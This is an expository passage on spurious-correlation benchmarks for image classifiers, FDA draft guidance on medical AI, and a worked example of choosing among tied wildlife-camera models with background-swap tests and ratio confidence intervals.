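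Developers who want to reduce reliance on spurious features must also choose a training method, and which method is best depends on the benchmark. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compares worst-group accuracies published by Yang and colleagues. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, and results on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

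Some of this disagreement may be due to chance. Worst-group accuracy on NICO++ averaged 37.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points across methods. At that accuracy, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of almost 7 points for a subgroup of 50 images, although testing every method on the same images makes the comparison more precise.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some subgroups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar problem. To measure similarity, they train one model in the ordinary way and another with more weight on rare subgroups, and then compare the probabilities that the two give to the correct labels in the worst subgroup:

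K = log(probability from the reweighted model / probability from the ordinary model)

A high K means that the spurious feature accounts for much of the task's difficulty. K is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so a method that works well on Waterbirds may address a problem that is nearly absent from NICO++. Choosing models by average, balanced or worst-class accuracy made little difference on ImageNetBG, which meets none of the three requirements.

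The researchers recommend calculating K for a new dataset and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. They tested this rule on eight datasets, treating each in turn as new, and it gave the best result or tied for it on five. But on MetaShift, the method selected by this rule had a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, while the method with the best average over all valid benchmarks reached 80.0%. Averaged over the eight datasets, the closest-benchmark rule reached 71.8%, compared with 72.3% for choosing the method by its average over valid benchmarks and 71.5% for choosing it by its average over all benchmarks. These differences are small, so the evidence for choosing by K is weak. If images from the intended setting are available, trying several methods on them is safer.

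### Official guidance for medical classifiers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software that classifies medical images. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers what developers should submit for this review. It recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly, for example across race, ethnicity, sex and age. The draft also includes an example model card, a short standard summary of a model.

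The recommendations are not binding, and developers can use another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA put the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its planned guidance. In October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that guidance on AI was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, so the final version may still be pending.

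Results by demographic group can show that a model works less well for older patients or for women, but they may not show that it misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. If drains are equally common in every age group, the model could perform equally well in all of them and still fail on most untreated patients. A hospital would need separate results for patients with and without drains, and for each scanner type and site if these differ from the ones used in development.

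### A procedure for choosing between tied models

Average accuracy is enough for choosing a model if three conditions hold. The images in use must come from the same source and in the same mix as the test images, all errors must cost about the same, and one model must lead by more than the margin of error. A small change of source need not matter, as the close match between results on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 suggests. If the leading models are tied or the images will change, a further test is worthwhile. The best choice of test depends on the change:

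| Expected change | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Objects in unusual surroundings | Swapped backgrounds, or real photographs ranked by their spurious features |
| A known cue will be missing | Accuracy on the subgroup without the cue |
| New cameras, hospitals or regions | Accuracy on images from sources left out of training |
| Noisier images | Core and spurious accuracy, with noise of the expected strength |

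Suppose a conservation group wants to identify animals in photographs from cameras at new sites. It has four classifiers and 10,000 labelled test photographs from its existing sites. Models A, B and C mislabel 10.0%, 10.2% and 10.4% of the test photographs, and model D mislabels 13.0%. For any two models, exactly one is correct on about 6% of the photographs, so the margin of error for the difference between their error rates is about 0.5 percentage points. The group drops model D and treats the other three as tied.

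The background will change most, so the group cuts the animals out of 1,000 of the photographs and pastes each one onto two other backgrounds, one from the existing sites and one from a new site.

| Model | Errors, original photographs | Errors, pasted on existing backgrounds | Errors, pasted on new backgrounds | Ratio of the two pasted error rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0% | 12% | 30% | 2.5 (2.1–3.0) |
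| B | 10.2% | 14% | 22% | 1.6 (1.3–1.9) |
| C | 10.4% | 20% | 26% | 1.3 (1.1–1.5) |

Model B makes the fewest errors on the new backgrounds. But model C already makes many errors when the pasted background comes from an existing site, so the editing itself seems to disturb it, and real photographs will not contain these flaws. To correct for this difference in general robustness, the group divides each model's error rate on new backgrounds by its error rate on existing ones. Like RCS, this compares error rates by their ratio instead of by the gap between them. If e(1) and e(2) are the two error rates and n is the number of images in each set, the approximate limits of the interval are

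ratio × exp(±1.96 × √((1 − e(1)) / (n × e(1)) + (1 − e(2)) / (n × e(2))))

If the same ratios hold for real photographs, the error rates at the new sites would be about 25% for model A, 16% for model B and 13.5% for model C. The group can rule out model A, whose interval lies entirely above the other two. The intervals for B and C overlap, and a direct comparison of their ratios does not rule out chance. To decide between B and C, the group needs real photographs from the new sites. If one model is right and the other wrong on a tenth of them, about 600 labelled photographs would reduce the margin of error to 2.5 points, the projected difference between the two models. The photographs should come from several sites, because images from one camera tend to share a background.
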